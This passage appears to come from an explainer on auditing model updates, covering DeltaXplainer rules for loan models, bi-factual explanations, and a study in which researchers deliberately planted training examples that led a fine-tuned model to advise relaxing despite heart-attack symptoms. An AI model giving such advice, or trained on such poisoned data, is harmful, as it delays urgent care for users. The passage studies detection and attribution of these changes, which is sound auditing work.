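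DeltaXplainer also misses applicants who get the same decision from both models for different reasons. It labels both applicants in the two-group table 0 because both models reject them. The changed rule does cause disagreements elsewhere, such as at (5, 1), where the old model accepts and the new one rejects. DeltaXplainer can detect this disagreement if the data include enough people near that point. An auditor could make detection more likely by adding both models' counterfactual inputs to the tree's training data.

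Those added inputs would have to be realistic, because implausible counterfactuals could produce rules about people who do not exist. In a demonstration with simulated loan applications, Rida and colleagues shifted applicants' age, salary and education, and DeltaXplainer returned four rules covering 6.4% of the data. Two of the rules apply only to people older than about 109 or 129. These rules correctly reflect the artificial shift, but they would not help a lender decide whether to release an update.

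Even a perfect set of rules can't show which changes a lender intended, because two lenders with different intentions but identical models and data would get the same rules. The rules help because a reviewer can easily compare them with a statement of permitted changes. If the lender has written that decisions for people in their first jobs must stay the same, the reviewer can count how many of the newly rejected applicants are in that group.

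### Bi-factual explanations

A bi-factual explanation compares two actual outcomes, rather than an actual outcome with a hypothetical one. For example, an auditor could ask why the old model rejected a retired applicant with savings of £60,000 but the new model accepted her. One answer could be that only the new model considers her savings.

An auditor can ask why the original and fine-tuned models decide differently about the same applicant. The answer directly explains the difference between the models, whereas a pair of counterfactuals leaves her to work it out herself. But the question only applies when the decisions differ. If both models reject an applicant, she can still ask why £20,000 more income would change one model's decision and not the other's, but she first needs counterfactuals to discover that difference.

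A bi-factual explanation can also describe how training caused the difference. Ciaperoni and colleagues tried to trace a response from their smallest fine-tuned model back to its training data. The response had advised a user to relax and see whether the symptoms persisted. They ranked the training examples by how closely their gradients matched the response's gradient. The top example described shortness of breath and jaw discomfort as possible signs of a heart attack, but its answer attributed them to anxiety or muscle strain and recommended relaxing. Most of the other examples in the top ten also gave advice that would delay urgent care.

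These examples are a plausible cause, but their similar gradients do not prove that the examples changed the response. A stronger test would be to remove them, retrain the model and check whether it recommends urgent care again. As a control, the same number of unrelated examples could be removed in a separate retraining run.

Even if the test succeeded, it would only identify the training examples responsible for the change. Ciaperoni and colleagues put the harmful advice into the training data on purpose. A developer who bought the same dataset believing it was sound would get the same model and the same ranking of examples. An auditor could tell the two cases apart only with a record of why each party chose the data.
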